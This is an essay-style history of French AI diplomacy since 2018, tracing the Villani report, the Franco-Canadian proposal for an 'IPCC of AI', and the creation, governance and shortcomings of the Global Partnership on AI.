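# From the Villani Report to the Global Partnership on AI and the Paris Summit: French AI Diplomacy, 2018 to 2026

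## What the Villani report proposed for Europe and the world

French AI diplomacy since 2018 begins with Cédric Villani's *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (2018), a report on AI strategy for France and Europe. Villani, a mathematician and member of the French parliament, delivered it to Prime Minister Édouard Philippe in March 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron announced a national AI strategy in a speech on 29 March. Later that year France and Canada proposed an international panel of experts, which they and other governments launched in June 2020 as the Global Partnership on AI. In February 2025 France hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris. Knowing about these later institutions makes it easy to read them back into Villani's report.

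Three international bodies recur in this history. The G7 brings together seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US) under a presidency that rotates each year. The EU also takes part. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is an intergovernmental body based in Paris that sets policy standards, mostly for richer countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC, or GIEC in French) assesses published climate research for governments.

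Villani's assignment from Philippe ran from 8 September 2017 to 8 March 2018. Of the six people the title page lists alongside Villani, four came from the advisory French Digital Council, one from the computer science institute Inria, one from the defence procurement agency and none from the foreign ministry. The team heard from hundreds of experts, and from thousands of members of the public through an online platform. It also travelled to Palo Alto, Beijing, Berlin, London, Tel Aviv and five other cities abroad, none of them in Canada.

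Cédric Villani presented his report to parliament's science and technology office on 5 April, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Présentation, ouverte à la presse, par M. Cédric Villani* (2018). At a later hearing, which the Assemblée nationale published as *Audition de M. Bertrand Pailhès, coordonnateur national de la stratégie d'intelligence artificielle*, he described his mission as a prelude to the president's announcement. The government was about to act, and his advice to it was mostly about domestic policy.

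### Dependence on American and Chinese systems

Villani described the United States and China as the leaders in AI, with investments far above Europe's, and said that Canada, the UK and especially Israel held key positions (p. 6; page numbers refer to the English edition unless marked as French). In July 2017, China had published a plan for an AI industry worth $150 billion by 2030. Villani roughly estimated that the American digital giants were worth $2.2 trillion, compared with $1.5 trillion for all the companies in the CAC 40, the main French share index (p. 19).

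Villani worried more about losing control than about losing sales. He argued that because digital value chains are global, the countries that lead in AI will capture much of the value of the systems they transform and also control those systems, which calls other countries' independence into question (p. 5). He pointed to France, where the education ministry had signed an agreement with Microsoft and the domestic intelligence service used software from the American company Palantir.

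Villani wrote that France and Europe were already "cybercolonies" in many respects (p. 6), a term he took from a 2013 Senate report by Catherine Morin-Desailly. His evidence was mostly about data. Over one month, the major American platforms received almost 80 per cent of visits to the 25 most popular sites in France, while Russia and China kept most of their users' data at home (p. 21). That figure measures web traffic, which is relevant to AI only if machine learning depends on accumulating data. Villani thought it mostly did, though he granted on the same page that small datasets can give significant results with the right model.

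Villani proposed a coordinated European response led by the state, because he thought market forces alone would not secure political independence (p. 6). He argued that France and Europe had to design their own model rather than imitate Silicon Valley, since creating a "European Google" would not necessarily win them a place (p. 8). His model depended on getting companies and public bodies to share data, and on concentrating effort in four sectors: health, environment, transport, and defence and security.

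The Villani report presented strict data protection as an advantage. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was to apply from May 2018, covers any company that processes Europeans' data, wherever it is based, and sets fines of 2 to 4 per cent of global turnover (p. 22). According to Villani, the big platforms had already won the contest over personal data, but France and Europe could still distinguish themselves in the next one, over data specific to particular industries (p. 25).

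### Starting with Germany

Villani wanted a small group of states with strong industries to start a European industrial policy, beginning "within a Franco-German axis" (p. 49). He saw northern Italy as a serious possible partner because of its robotics, and a bid for a large European robotics project already had strong French, German and Italian participation (p. 50). He also thought Switzerland, though outside the EU, had industrial and academic skills worth using.

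In Villani's view, transport could go straight to the European level because Europe had a large market and powerful French and German carmakers and parts suppliers (p. 50). National laws differed too much for this in health, defence and energy, so he proposed first consolidating each country's own industry and then deploying across Europe, and he suggested a special mission to map the obstacles (pp. 49–50).

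The French original has five annexes on particular sectors that do not appear in the English contents list, and the one on transport gives details of the plan. Villani (2018) proposed two structures there (French p. 212). An agency for disruptive innovation would fund research by setting challenges. Macron had already announced this idea, with the American defence research agency DARPA as its model. Shared platforms would let carmakers, road operators, telecoms companies and AI firms pool their data and test products together, much as France and Germany were already doing at a cross-border site for self-driving cars between Metz and Merzig. Villani recommended that the law allow cars that drive themselves while a driver stands ready to take over from 2022, and cars that need no driver in certain uses from 2028 (French p. 214). The tests were meant to produce technical standards for the whole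 world (French p. 213), and this is one of the few places where he explained how European industrial policy would lead to influence abroad.

Villani was much gloomier about chips. Europe was "neither sovereign nor autonomous" across the production chain, least of all in advanced processors and memory, and it would struggle to catch up by conventional means (p. 51). He therefore favoured new designs. Neuromorphic chips, which imitate the organisation of the brain, keep memory and computation close together and use less precise arithmetic in return for large energy savings. IBM's TrueNorth chip drew 20 milliwatts per square centimetre when running neural networks, 5,000 times less than the 100 watts drawn by conventional computers (p. 52). The comparison somewhat overstates the chip's advantage, since the networks had to be trained elsewhere. Villani suggested an innovation challenge to build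 a supercomputer, or AI hardware small enough to embed in other devices, using only European technology. He cited as a precedent China's Sunway TaihuLight, which reached the top of the world supercomputer ranking with older-generation Chinese components (p. 53).

He also wanted a shared European cloud for AI. He thought few projects needed thousands of graphics processors at once and the great majority could manage with dozens (p. 53). That was reasonably accurate in 2018, but companies now train leading models on tens of thousands of such chips or more. A partnership between the state and a European company would provide the cloud, but his experts could name only one company that seemed able to compete internationally, the French firm OVH (p. 54). This proposal is slightly at odds with his rejection of a European Google, because it called for public help for a European champion.

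Villani opposed using trade agreements to guarantee the free flow of data out of Europe, a guarantee the large technology companies had long lobbied for. He thought it would be "a serious setback for Europe", leaving it unable to restrict flows later (p. 31). He called the Privacy Shield, the agreement that then covered many transfers to the United States, a transitional arrangement with too many grey areas, and urged the EU to negotiate a legally stronger agreement.

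### What became of the European proposals

Much of this happened in some form, though more often through EU law than through Franco-German cooperation. Article 21 of the Treaty of Aachen, which Macron and Chancellor Angela Merkel signed in January 2019, commits France and Germany to closer cooperation on research, AI and disruptive innovation. The two countries did not create a joint agency, but Germany founded its own, SPRIND, in 2019, and the EU launched the European Innovation Council in 2021. A French decree of June 2021 allowed self-driving cars at the first of Villani's two levels onto the roads from September 2022, the year he had named.

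Villani asked for a copyright exception so that researchers could mine texts and databases (p. 29). The EU's 2019 copyright directive created one, along with a weaker exception for everyone else that doesn't apply if the rights holder objects. He also wanted public authorities to have access to some private data in the general interest (p. 28). Since September 2025, the Data Act has let public bodies demand company data in cases of exceptional need. The EU was already reforming some of these rules when Villani wrote, so the similarities are poor evidence of his influence.

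The EU only partly followed Villani's hard line on data transfers. Its Court of Justice struck down the Privacy Shield in July 2020, which supported his doubts, but the European Commission approved a successor in July 2023. A protocol on free data flows between the EU and Japan took effect in July 2024. It is the kind of trade clause he had warned against, although it lets each side protect personal data.

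Results have fallen furthest short of the ambition in hardware. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing programme, has bought shared machines since 2018, and the EU widened its remit to include AI in 2024. Its largest computer, JUPITER, opened in Germany in September 2025 and runs mainly on chips from the American company Nvidia. The EU's Chips Act of 2023 aims for a fifth of world semiconductor production by 2030, but in April 2025 the European Court of Auditors cited a Commission forecast of 11.7 per cent.

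### The climate model, the G7 and the ILO

Villani put his main proposals for the international agenda on one page of the ecology chapter (p. 103). France could first propose a study of how AI helps or hinders the UN's sustainable development goals, which governments adopted in 2015 and which cover areas such as poverty, health and climate. He wrote that no other country had started such a study. France could also propose a major event modelled on COP 21, the 2015 climate conference in Paris. Finally, it could press the link between the ecological and digital transitions in international forums, particularly the G7, where talks on AI had begun and where France was to hold the presidency in 2019.

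These suggestions were modest compared with the institutions that came later. COP 21 produced a treaty, but the event Villani had in mind would "showcase exemplary and high-impact initiatives" without any negotiation. Of these suggestions, the study was the closest to a scientific assessment, which is a review of existing research to inform governments. But it was to be done only once, and it focused more on AI's effects on development and the environment than on AI in general.

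In the chapter on employment, Villani proposed one other task for an international body. A small software firm may capture much of a car's value while the carmaker pays to retrain thousands of workers. He suggested that the International Labour Organization (the UN agency for work) or sectoral committees of employers and unions could run one or two trial negotiations on sharing the retraining cost along the whole value chain (pp. 97–98).

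### Autonomous weapons and existential risk

France opened the discussion of lethal autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2013, and a group of government experts held its first session there at the end of 2017 (p. 125). Villani wanted France to stay in the lead on rules and good practice for these weapons "without having to forego advanced capabilities" or fall behind other states. Defence was one of his four priority sectors, and in the French annex on the subject he called AI necessary for keeping the upper hand over potential adversaries (French p. 219).

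Autonomous weapons were hard to define for regulation, because a broad definition would cover systems that armies already had and a narrow one would cover nothing. Villani proposed a scale of autonomy like the one for cars, under which remotely piloted systems, anti-missile defences, torpedoes, and guidance and surveillance systems would not count as lethal autonomous weapons (p. 126). He thought the public was really worried about a machine that could handle any situation as a human can, which many experts considered distant and unlikely. Rules with such a high threshold would have affected almost nothing that armies then used. France's stated position was that humans remain responsible for lethal force. For the rules, he suggested considering how much human involvement to require, periodic reviews of systems that keep learning, and ways to abort a mission.

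The French original of the Villani report is more cautious about international rules than the English edition. The English edition says that regulations and guides to good practice "need to be established at an international level" and that France must help to define them (p. 126). In the French, Villani wrote that France should play a leading part if such rules were to emerge (French p. 154).

Villani's one institutional proposal in this field was an observatory on the non-proliferation of autonomous weapons (p. 127). Private companies, not the military, now made the technical building blocks for civilian purposes, and anyone with some training in AI could turn them into makeshift weapons, so controls on arms exports would miss much of the problem. The observatory would permanently monitor such weapons and anticipate the threats they pose, modelled on the existing one for nuclear, biological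 and chemical arms. Villani did not say who would belong to it or whether it would be French or international.

Villani said very little about the danger that AI might pose to humanity as a whole. The executive summary mentions "speculative considerations on the existential threats of AI" but turns to algorithms already in daily use (p. 14), which can discriminate or decide without explanation in credit, hiring, policing and the courts. He did not argue that the existential threats were unreal. The introduction suggests why he distrusted the subject. In it he grouped the idea of an all-powerful machine with "the myth of Singularity", the supposed moment when machines outstrip human intelligence, and observed that prominent figures in the AI industry promoted such stories (p. 5). He thought California's dominance "in word and in thought" encouraged the belief that technology could develop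 in only one way, and he wanted Europe to resist that belief.

### Quebec's agency

A single paragraph headed "An international debate", at the end of the chapter on ethics (pp. 129–130), bears most directly on later French diplomacy. It mainly lists what others were doing. The French researcher Yann LeCun had helped to start a partnership on ethics among large companies, the AI company DeepMind had an ethics department, the UK had announced a national ethics committee, and UNESCO had opened an international reflection. Villani reported that Quebec had just proposed an international agency, modelled on the anti-doping agency, that Montreal could host. The paragraph ends with the sentence "All these efforts must be encouraged."

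Here too the translation is firmer than the original. In French these efforts "can be encouraged" (*peuvent être encouragés*, French p. 157). The two versions also differ on a European network of national ethics committees. In English, "certain" people already imagine such a network, whereas in French Villani wrote that one could imagine it, which sounds more like his own suggestion. Both versions present the agency as Quebec's idea. Villani gave it one sentence and did not describe its members, powers, budget or relation to governments.

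No international panel of experts appears in either edition's table of contents, or in the relevant passages on European industry, the international agenda, autonomous weapons and the governance of ethics. The standing expert body that the report describes in some detail is national, an ethics committee for digital technology and AI modelled on the one France has had for the life sciences since 1983 (pp. 128–129). The committee would give opinions and organise public debate. The president, ministers, the heads of the parliamentary assemblies and universities could put questions to it, and it would advise the state on matters such as France's position on autonomous weapons.

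The comparison with doping also implies a body unlike the IPCC. The World Anti-Doping Agency writes a code and monitors whether sports bodies comply with it, while the IPCC reviews research and leaves the rules to governments. When France and Canada proposed their panel later in 2018, they modeled it on the IPCC.

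## From a Franco-Canadian panel to the Global Partnership on AI, 2018 to 2020

Macron, not Villani, proposed a panel modelled on the IPCC, calling for an "IPCC of AI" (*GIEC de l'intelligence artificielle*) in his speech of 29 March 2018. French officials kept using the phrase long after the project's official name had changed. The United Nations University, which published a case for such a panel, also noted that Macron had proposed one before France and Canada announced theirs.

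Canada was also working on AI through the G7, whose innovation ministers adopted a statement on it in Montreal on 28 March, the day before Macron spoke. Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*, credits Canada with leading the G7's work on AI, "and thus the global governance of AI", since 2018. This gives Canada too much credit for the panel. Canada held the G7 presidency and brought the other members together, but the idea of modelling the panel on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change came from Macron.

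### From study group to panel

Macron and Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, announced a joint plan on 7 June 2018, just before the G7 summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. In Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, the Canadian innovation minister, Navdeep Bains, and the French research minister, Frédérique Vidal, called for an "international study group", without mentioning the IPCC. Its members would be government experts and recognised experts from science, industry and civil society. The group would analyse scientific, technical and socioeconomic information and identify the consequences of AI, and it had to be able to "work independently". A small permanent structure would support it.

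Much of this resembles a scientific assessment, although the ministers also wanted the group to share best practices and help countries coordinate. They left the design to a task force, which was to report by the end of the year on the group's scope, governance and implementation, and share the results within the G7.

Macron returned to the climate comparison on 12 November, when he opened the UN's Internet Governance Forum at UNESCO in Paris. Macron (2018), in *IGF 2018 Speech by French President Emmanuel Macron*, promised to use France's G7 presidency in 2019 to create "an equivalent of the renowned IPCC for artificial intelligence". He wanted it to have a large scope and work with scientists, civil society and innovators. The OECD would support it on innovation and UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, on ethics. He thought a genuine IPCC of AI required ethical reflection.

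Macron's plan already differed from the IPCC, since he was asking one body both to establish facts and to help decide what was right. The United States had not yet publicly objected to it.

In the same speech, Macron described a "Californian" internet run by dominant private companies and a Chinese one run by the state, and called for a third way based on regulation that governments, companies and civil society would design together. Villani had made a similar argument about AI eight months earlier. Macron did not present the panel as an instrument of regulation, but American officials who worried about his intentions could find plenty in the speech to support their concerns.

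On 6 December, at a G7 conference in Montreal, Trudeau and Mounir Mahjoubi, France's secretary of state for digital affairs, announced the mandate of the study group, which had become the International Panel on AI (IPAI). According to the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, its mission would be to "support and guide the responsible adoption of AI". It would write reports and assessments at its members' request, set up working groups to share information, convene international AI initiatives, follow what the G7, G20, OECD and UN were doing, and look for gaps.

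The mandate covered six perspectives: science and technology, economic transformation, human rights, society, geopolitics and cultural diversity. As examples of themes, the two governments listed access to data, privacy, trust, the future of work, and law and justice, and they expected to refine the scope over time. The mandate did not mention military uses or catastrophic risks, though the geopolitical perspective could have covered military uses. It also omitted the June promise that the experts would work independently. Because members would request the reports, governments could also keep awkward questions off the agenda.

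The mandate left the panel's membership open. Mahjoubi told *Technology Review* that it would include G7 and EU countries, according to Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018), but the other participants were still unclear. France used the Montreal conference to recruit them. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, Chivot argued in *French Proposal for an "IPCC of AI"* that the plan would set back global cooperation on AI.

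### The declaration of May 2019

Bains and Cédric O, who had succeeded Mahjoubi, published a draft declaration in Paris on 16 May 2019, after a meeting of G7 digital ministers. *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (Government of Canada, 2019) lists the ten shared values to which participants would commit, including human rights, innovation, transparency, sustainable development, bridging digital divides and the protection of "democratic values, processes and institutions". A country that wanted to take part in the panel's expert work would therefore also have to make a political commitment.

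The ministers also announced the panel's main bodies: a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups on particular topics, and an annual conference of experts called the Multistakeholder Experts Group Plenary. They planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz that August. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the UK, New Zealand and the EU had expressed interest. The United States was the only G7 member that had neither sponsored the panel nor expressed interest in it.

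The two governments issued slightly different English versions of the announcement. In the Canadian version, O says that "an international platform" will be necessary for AI to develop sustainably. In the French government's *Canada and France work with international community to support the responsible use* (2019), he says "an international expertise" instead. The French version also gives governance as an example of a working group's topic, which the Canadian version omits. These differences may be accidents of translation and editing, but the project never fully settled whether it was meant to be a platform for cooperation or a source of expertise.

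The panel's French name emphasised expertise. In its French text, the French government called the panel a *groupe international d'experts en intelligence artificielle*, closely echoing the IPCC's French name, *Groupe d'experts intergouvernemental sur l'évolution du climat*. The panel's French and English names both used "international" where the IPCC's use "intergovernmental".

### How the plan compared with the IPCC

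The G7 governments had approved the creation of the IPCC in 1988, according to the École de Paris du management, so an AI panel that began in the G7 had a good precedent. But the IPCC sits under two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, and its procedures differ considerably from what Canada and France published in 2018 and 2019.

| | IPCC | Planned International Panel on AI |
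|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts? | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. A bureau of scientists, whom governments elect, chooses among them. | The mandate sets no procedure. The June 2018 statement combined government experts with outside ones. |
| Does it assess research or run projects? | It assesses published research and does no original research. | It would write reports and assessments on request, and run working groups to share information. |
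| Do governments approve the text? | Yes. They approve each summary for policymakers line by line. | The mandate has no approval procedure. |
| Who may join? | Any member state of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization. | Governments that accept the shared values, with the G7 and EU countries first. |

Government approval is the most important difference. It makes the IPCC slow and lets reluctant governments weaken the summaries, although the scientists can refuse changes that contradict the underlying report. But a government that has accepted a finding line by line can't easily dismiss it in later negotiations. The planned panel's experts would not have needed government approval, but their reports would have bound nobody, and a government that disliked one could have ignored it.

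Open membership supports the same purpose. In 2012, 94 governments created IPBES, the equivalent body for biodiversity, which now has 147 member states (Fondation pour la recherche sur la biodiversité, 2025). A panel limited to countries with similar political values could produce good research, but it would struggle to establish facts that the whole world accepted.

The United Nations University made the best case for copying the IPCC. It argued that AI, like the climate, was complex and uncertain, and that a panel could supply "a solid base of facts and benchmarks" for measuring progress. It also pointed out that the IPCC's work had underpinned the policies that led to the Paris Agreement. The analogy is weak, however, because climate scientists mostly study one physical system and publish what they find, whereas companies hold much of the important evidence about AI. The IPCC also takes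 about six years to complete a full assessment, so a similar assessment of language models begun in 2018 would have appeared after ChatGPT's release.

### The demand for independence

In August 2019, the month of the Biarritz summit, an article in *Nature* argued that the planned panel had to be independent and free from undue influence. Governments could influence it because they would request the reports and run the organisation. AI companies, which had money at stake in the conclusions, could influence it through the experts they would send to the working groups.

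The final design met this demand only in part. Academics and people from civil society sat alongside industry experts, and governments did not have to approve their reports line by line. But according to Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*, a news report on a Dutch government mailing site, the working groups would sit below a steering committee, the experts' plenary and a ruling council that included government ministers. The secretariat went to the OECD, which answers to its member governments. Bertrand Braunschweig, the interim director of the Paris base, was also a director at the state institute Inria, and in May 2020 he was finalising the list of experts.

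The published plans contained little to protect the experts' independence, so it depended on the restraint of governments and the balance of each working group. This does not prove that anyone interfered with the experts' conclusions. Governments also intervene in the IPCC's work, but its rules make their interventions visible and place them at a set stage, after scientists have written the text.

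### The American objection

The Trump administration stayed out because it feared regulation. Omaar (2020), in *U.S. Global Leadership on AI a Welcome Development*, explained that the administration thought its European allies would use the forum to push for aggressive rules without clear evidence of harm. Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* similarly reports that the Americans argued that too much focus on regulation would hamper US innovation.

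The objection had little basis in the panel's design. The panel would have had no power to make rules, and five of the ten values in the declaration concerned innovation, sustainable development, inclusion, digital divides and scientific collaboration, which posed little threat to American companies. The objection was more accurate as a prediction of where Europe was heading. In the summer of 2019, Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, promised to propose AI legislation within her first hundred days. That September, Bertrand Pailhès, who coordinated France's AI strategy, told the Assemblée nationale's science and technology office that Europe had to assert its own model against political influences from Asia and commercial ones from North America. An expert panel with a French co-founder might well have supplied arguments for that model.

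The panel did not launch at Biarritz as planned. Pailhès nevertheless described the summit as a success, saying that an agreement there between Canada and the OECD, with support from G7 members, had made it possible to create the body. It was now named the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), but he still called it the "IPCC of AI" and said it would provide independent worldwide expertise to inform democratic debate and the direction of the technology. The support he described can't have included American membership, because the United States was still refusing to join the following January.

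Pailhès did not explain the new name. The sponsors may well have hoped to reassure Washington, since "partnership" suggests governments and companies working together rather than a panel of experts passing judgement. The timing fits, but no official quoted in the reporting gave this as the reason.

The link to the OECD probably had a similar purpose. On 22 May 2019, six days after Bains and O presented their declaration, the OECD's 36 members and six other countries adopted its AI Principles, the first standard on AI agreed between governments. Five of the principles concern AI itself. It should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, be transparent, and be secure and safe, and someone should be accountable for it. The other five are policy recommendations for governments, such as investing in research and preparing workers for change. The principles aren't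 legally binding.

The United States endorsed the OECD principles while staying out of the Franco-Canadian panel, so it evidently did not object to human rights or democratic values as goals for AI. It disliked the idea of a new body that might turn such goals into rules. Placing the secretariat inside the OECD, where the United States already had a seat, and tying the partnership to principles it had already accepted reduced that risk. Sarah Box, an OECD official, later said that countries had "needed to reach a certain comfort level with the concept". Macron had wanted UNESCO to handle the ethical questions, but it ended up as an observer. The United States had left UNESCO at the end of 2018, which probably hurt UNESCO's chances of a larger role.

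### The Paris forum

France held the Global Forum on AI for Humanity in Paris from 28 to 30 October 2019. According to the May announcement, the forum was meant to identify priorities for the panel. Before the event, Pailhès told parliament that it would bring 300 leading scientists to the Institut de France to discuss technical questions as well as robustness, employment, public acceptance and how to mobilise other countries. He expected their discussions to contribute to a work programme for 2020. The forum was the closest equivalent to the meeting of specialists that Macron had promised for the middle of the year.

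Pailhès said openly that the forum was partly a diplomatic initiative and that he wanted Paris and France to take a leading role. He added that Canada also wanted to establish Montreal in the field. The later decision to support the partnership from both cities gave each government a result it could present to its own public.

The forum did not lead the United States to join. In January 2020, as the United States began its G7 presidency, Northeastern University's *The G7 wants to regulate artificial intelligence* reported that Washington still considered the plan overly restrictive. The new name and the OECD agreement, concessions made at least four months earlier, had not been enough to win its support.

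### Why Washington joined

The reversal came on 28 May 2020, at a US-chaired video meeting of G7 science and technology ministers about COVID-19. According to IEEE-USA, an American engineers' association, the results included launching GPAI to advance AI that "reflects shared democratic values", with an initial focus on the pandemic. The ministers had only declared their intention to launch the partnership, though some reports treated this as the launch itself. The founding members launched it on 15 June.

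Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave China as the reason the United States joined. He told the Associated Press, in a story Daily Excelsior ran as *US joins G7 artificial intelligence group to counter China*, that democracies needed shared principles to counter China's record of "twisting technology" in ways that threaten civil liberties. He complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. In the *Wall Street Journal* the same week, he accused the Chinese Communist Party of using AI to find and punish critics of its response to the pandemic. On Twitter he wrote that the pandemic had shown why AI had to respect privacy and freedom.

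Rémi Quirion, Quebec's chief scientist, welcomed the decision, which he found "a bit surprising on the basis of earlier discussions". He thought China's rapid progress had convinced the Americans "that it was better to partner than play on its own". Quirion was interpreting another government's motives, but he had followed the negotiations, and his reading agrees with Kratsios's public statements.

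Global Government Forum inferred something slightly different, that Washington feared China would otherwise gain too much influence within the group. This is hard to believe, because China was not a member and none of the published plans gave it a role. Kratsios was complaining about UN standards bodies, where China did have a seat.

Omaar emphasised changes in the partnership itself. She wrote that it was now set up to develop research agendas, train workers and encourage innovation, and she welcomed American membership. The think tank she wrote for had published Chivot's attack on the "IPCC of AI" eighteen months before, so people who had feared a regulatory panel evidently saw much less to fear in the new body. American officials may have agreed. But the biggest known changes date from 2019, and the United States still refused to join after them, so its worsening relationship with China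 better explains why it decided to join in May 2020. The pandemic helped to worsen that relationship and also gave the partnership an urgent task that was hard to oppose.

### The launch without China

Fifteen founding members launched GPAI on 15 June 2020. They were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Union. They included every government that had expressed interest in May 2019. All the member countries except India and Singapore belonged to the OECD, and none was in Africa or South America.

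In their joint statement, the founders set out to guide the responsible development and use of AI, "grounded in human rights ...", almost exactly the words Bains and Vidal had used in June 2018. The method had changed more. The founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice" by supporting advanced research and applied activities, with working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Macron had asked for a body to tell the world what was known about AI, but the new partnership would instead help a group of mostly rich democracies work on it together.

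China's absence mattered because Villani had named it, with the United States, as one of the two leaders in AI. China had shown some willingness to discuss common principles, and in June 2019 it joined the rest of the G20 in endorsing principles drawn from the OECD's. Pailhès told parliament that China's recent adoption of its own ethical principles should give Europeans pause, because they saw ethics as what set them apart. Neither the mandate nor the May 2019 announcement excluded China by name, but the required commitment to democratic values and institutions would have been a serious obstacle. France and Canada had needed the United States because it had the strongest AI industry, but it joined on Kratsios's argument that membership was a way to counter China, which would have made inviting China even harder.

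## How the Global Partnership on AI worked, and its merger with the OECD's programme

GPAI's founders only outlined its bodies in June 2020. The revised *Terms of Reference* (2022), which its member governments approved in Tokyo that November, set out its full structure. The text imposed no legal obligations, excluded work on national defence, and directed GPAI to concentrate on applying AI rather than on developing norms or policy. It also gave GPAI the task of assessing "the scientific, technical and socio-economic information relevant to understanding AI impacts", which closely follows the IPCC's mandate. In practice GPAI ran projects, and experts and governments never quite agreed on their purpose.

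### Who decided what

The Council of member governments had the final say. Ministers met once a year to admit new members and approve the themes for the experts' work. Officials met three times a year as the Executive Council, which approved projects, appointed experts and set the budget. If anyone objected to a decision, the members voted, and it needed a two-thirds majority to pass.

The Steering Committee was the only body in which experts voted alongside governments. It had twelve seats, six for governments and six for experts. The expert seats went to the chair of the experts' plenary and to one representative each from science, industry, civil society, labour and international organisations. The committee drew up the annual work plan and assigned experts to working groups.

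The experts served as individuals, without pay, for three years. Each government could nominate up to three, and other experts could nominate themselves. The partnership expected them to work six to eight hours a month, according to GPAI's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2021). There were about 150 experts by March 2024.

The secretariat at the OECD organised the governments' meetings and papers, but the members barred it from the substance of the experts' work. The experts relied instead on two centres of expertise, later renamed Expert Support Centres. The *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) gave the centres the job of supporting the experts' projects but did not divide the four themes between them. According to the 2021 FAQ, the Montreal centre supported responsible AI (including a subgroup on the pandemic) and data governance,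 while the Paris centre supported the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

France gave the Paris role to Inria, which organised the meetings of its two working groups, helped them carry out their projects, and could accept and spend outside money on their behalf. In September 2023 Inria also helped Montreal run GPAI's first innovation workshop, where 19 experts and 59 government delegates spent two days planning projects on generative AI and the environment.

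Canada's centre, CEIMIA, is a non-profit with its own board. CEIMIA's *Activity Report* (2025) names the global head of AI policy at Amazon's cloud business as the board's chair in 2023–24, an awkward link for a body that was supposed to be free of undue influence. GPAI's rules required experts to declare conflicts of interest and withdraw from decisions that affected them, but did not mention the centres' directors.

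### From proposal to publication

The experts suggested a theme, the incoming chair worked it into a proposal, and ministers approved it. The working groups then proposed projects based on it, the Steering Committee combined these into a work plan, and the Executive Council approved the plan. At least three experts led each project and could bring in outside researchers.

Governments could comment on drafts, but the final text needed only the approval of the project leads. The other experts reviewed it before it went to the Council, and a disclaimer stated whose views it represented. Governments therefore had most of their power at the start, when they chose the projects. A single member could also stop any collaboration that involved significant outside funding. Ministers could base a public statement or recommendation on a finished report, but they did not have to.

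Members paid for the secretariat in equal voluntary shares, which stood at €54,000 a year by 2024, or about €1.6 million if all 29 paid. Canada and France funded their own centres. Projects relied on seed money, and their chances of growing depended heavily on whether wealthy member governments or other donors took an interest. By March 2024, CEIMIA had put C$3.5 million into projects and attracted a further C$7.7 million. The UK was by far the largest outside contributor, with C$5.4 million, mostly for work on data. Singapore gave C$1.5 million for a project on technologies that let organisations analyse data while protecting privacy.

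### An energy database and ten principles for work

Weave, a database of British electricity use, grew out of GPAI's climate work. In 2021 GPAI had published 48 recommendations to governments on AI and climate change. AI could help balance electricity grids and cut emissions, but researchers lacked accessible, standardised data on how much power people use and where. CEIMIA and the Centre for AI and Climate set out to provide this data, starting with smart-meter readings from the companies that run Britain's local electricity networks. With more than £1.2 million from the British government, they put the readings into a form that data scientists could find and use.

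According to CEIMIA's *Rapport d'activités* (2025), Weave holds more than 2 billion rows of data from over 2 million homes, the largest open collection of its kind in the world. People in more than 40 countries have downloaded the data. The clearest government use was a hackathon at the UK Prime Minister's Office. These are modest policy results, and CEIMIA reports no cut in emissions or change in how anyone runs a grid, although researchers can keep using the data long after the project ends.

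The future of work group, which the Paris centre supported, examined what employers owe their workers when they introduce AI. It worked with Fairwork, a research project based at the Oxford Internet Institute that rates companies on their labour standards. They consulted businesses, unions and international organisations, and published ten principles in November 2022. Under the principles, employers should, among other things, use workers' data fairly, give workers a collective voice and be able to explain automated decisions.

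The principles were voluntary, and Fairwork, rather than a government, followed up on them. In 2023 it assessed conditions at Sama, whose workers in East Africa label data for AI developers. In 2024 the EU adopted rules on the algorithmic management of platform workers that partly overlap with the principles. But the European Commission had proposed those rules in December 2021, almost a year before the principles appeared, so they are not evidence of GPAI's influence.

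### Summits and growth

Canada hosted the first annual summit online in December 2020, and Trudeau and Macron opened its Council meeting. Paris followed in 2021, Tokyo in 2022 and New Delhi in 2023. Membership grew from 15 to 25 in November 2021 and to 29 a year later, where it stayed until the merger. The new members included Argentina, Brazil and Senegal, GPAI's first members in South America and Africa. *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), a largely critical account from the American think tank Brookings, calls this expansion GPAI's most demonstrable success.

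### What went wrong

Brookings traces many of GPAI's problems to its founders, Canada and France, which had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership and gave their two centres oversight of all the substantive work. Other members felt little ownership as a result. Brookings misdates both countries' G7 presidencies by a year, so its account of the early history needs some care, but GPAI's own documents support much of the criticism. Members responded in 2022 by allowing national AI institutes in other countries to support individual projects. In December 2023, more than three years after the partnership began, they also approved a third centre, at Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT) in Tokyo, to work on generative AI.

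Funding was also precarious. To attract members, the founders had let them expect small or voluntary contributions, and the resulting uncertainty caused frequent staff turnover. Brookings estimates that a new international body needs at least $5–7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. CEIMIA received British and Singaporean funding, so Brookings overstates the difficulty, at least for a non-profit, when it argues that governments find it nearly impossible to fund another government's centre. The difficulty may have been greater for Inria, which belongs to the French state.

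The dispute between experts and governments over GPAI's role did more damage. Many experts had joined to make policy recommendations, but the United States and some large European countries insisted from the outset that policy was for governments and that GPAI should supply practical tools. Brookings blames this confusion for frustrating experts and for "a dearth of useful outputs". GPAI's own texts did little to clear it up. The 2021 FAQ promised annual reports and recommendations, and the 2022 terms steered GPAI away from policy while still allowing "practical recommendations".

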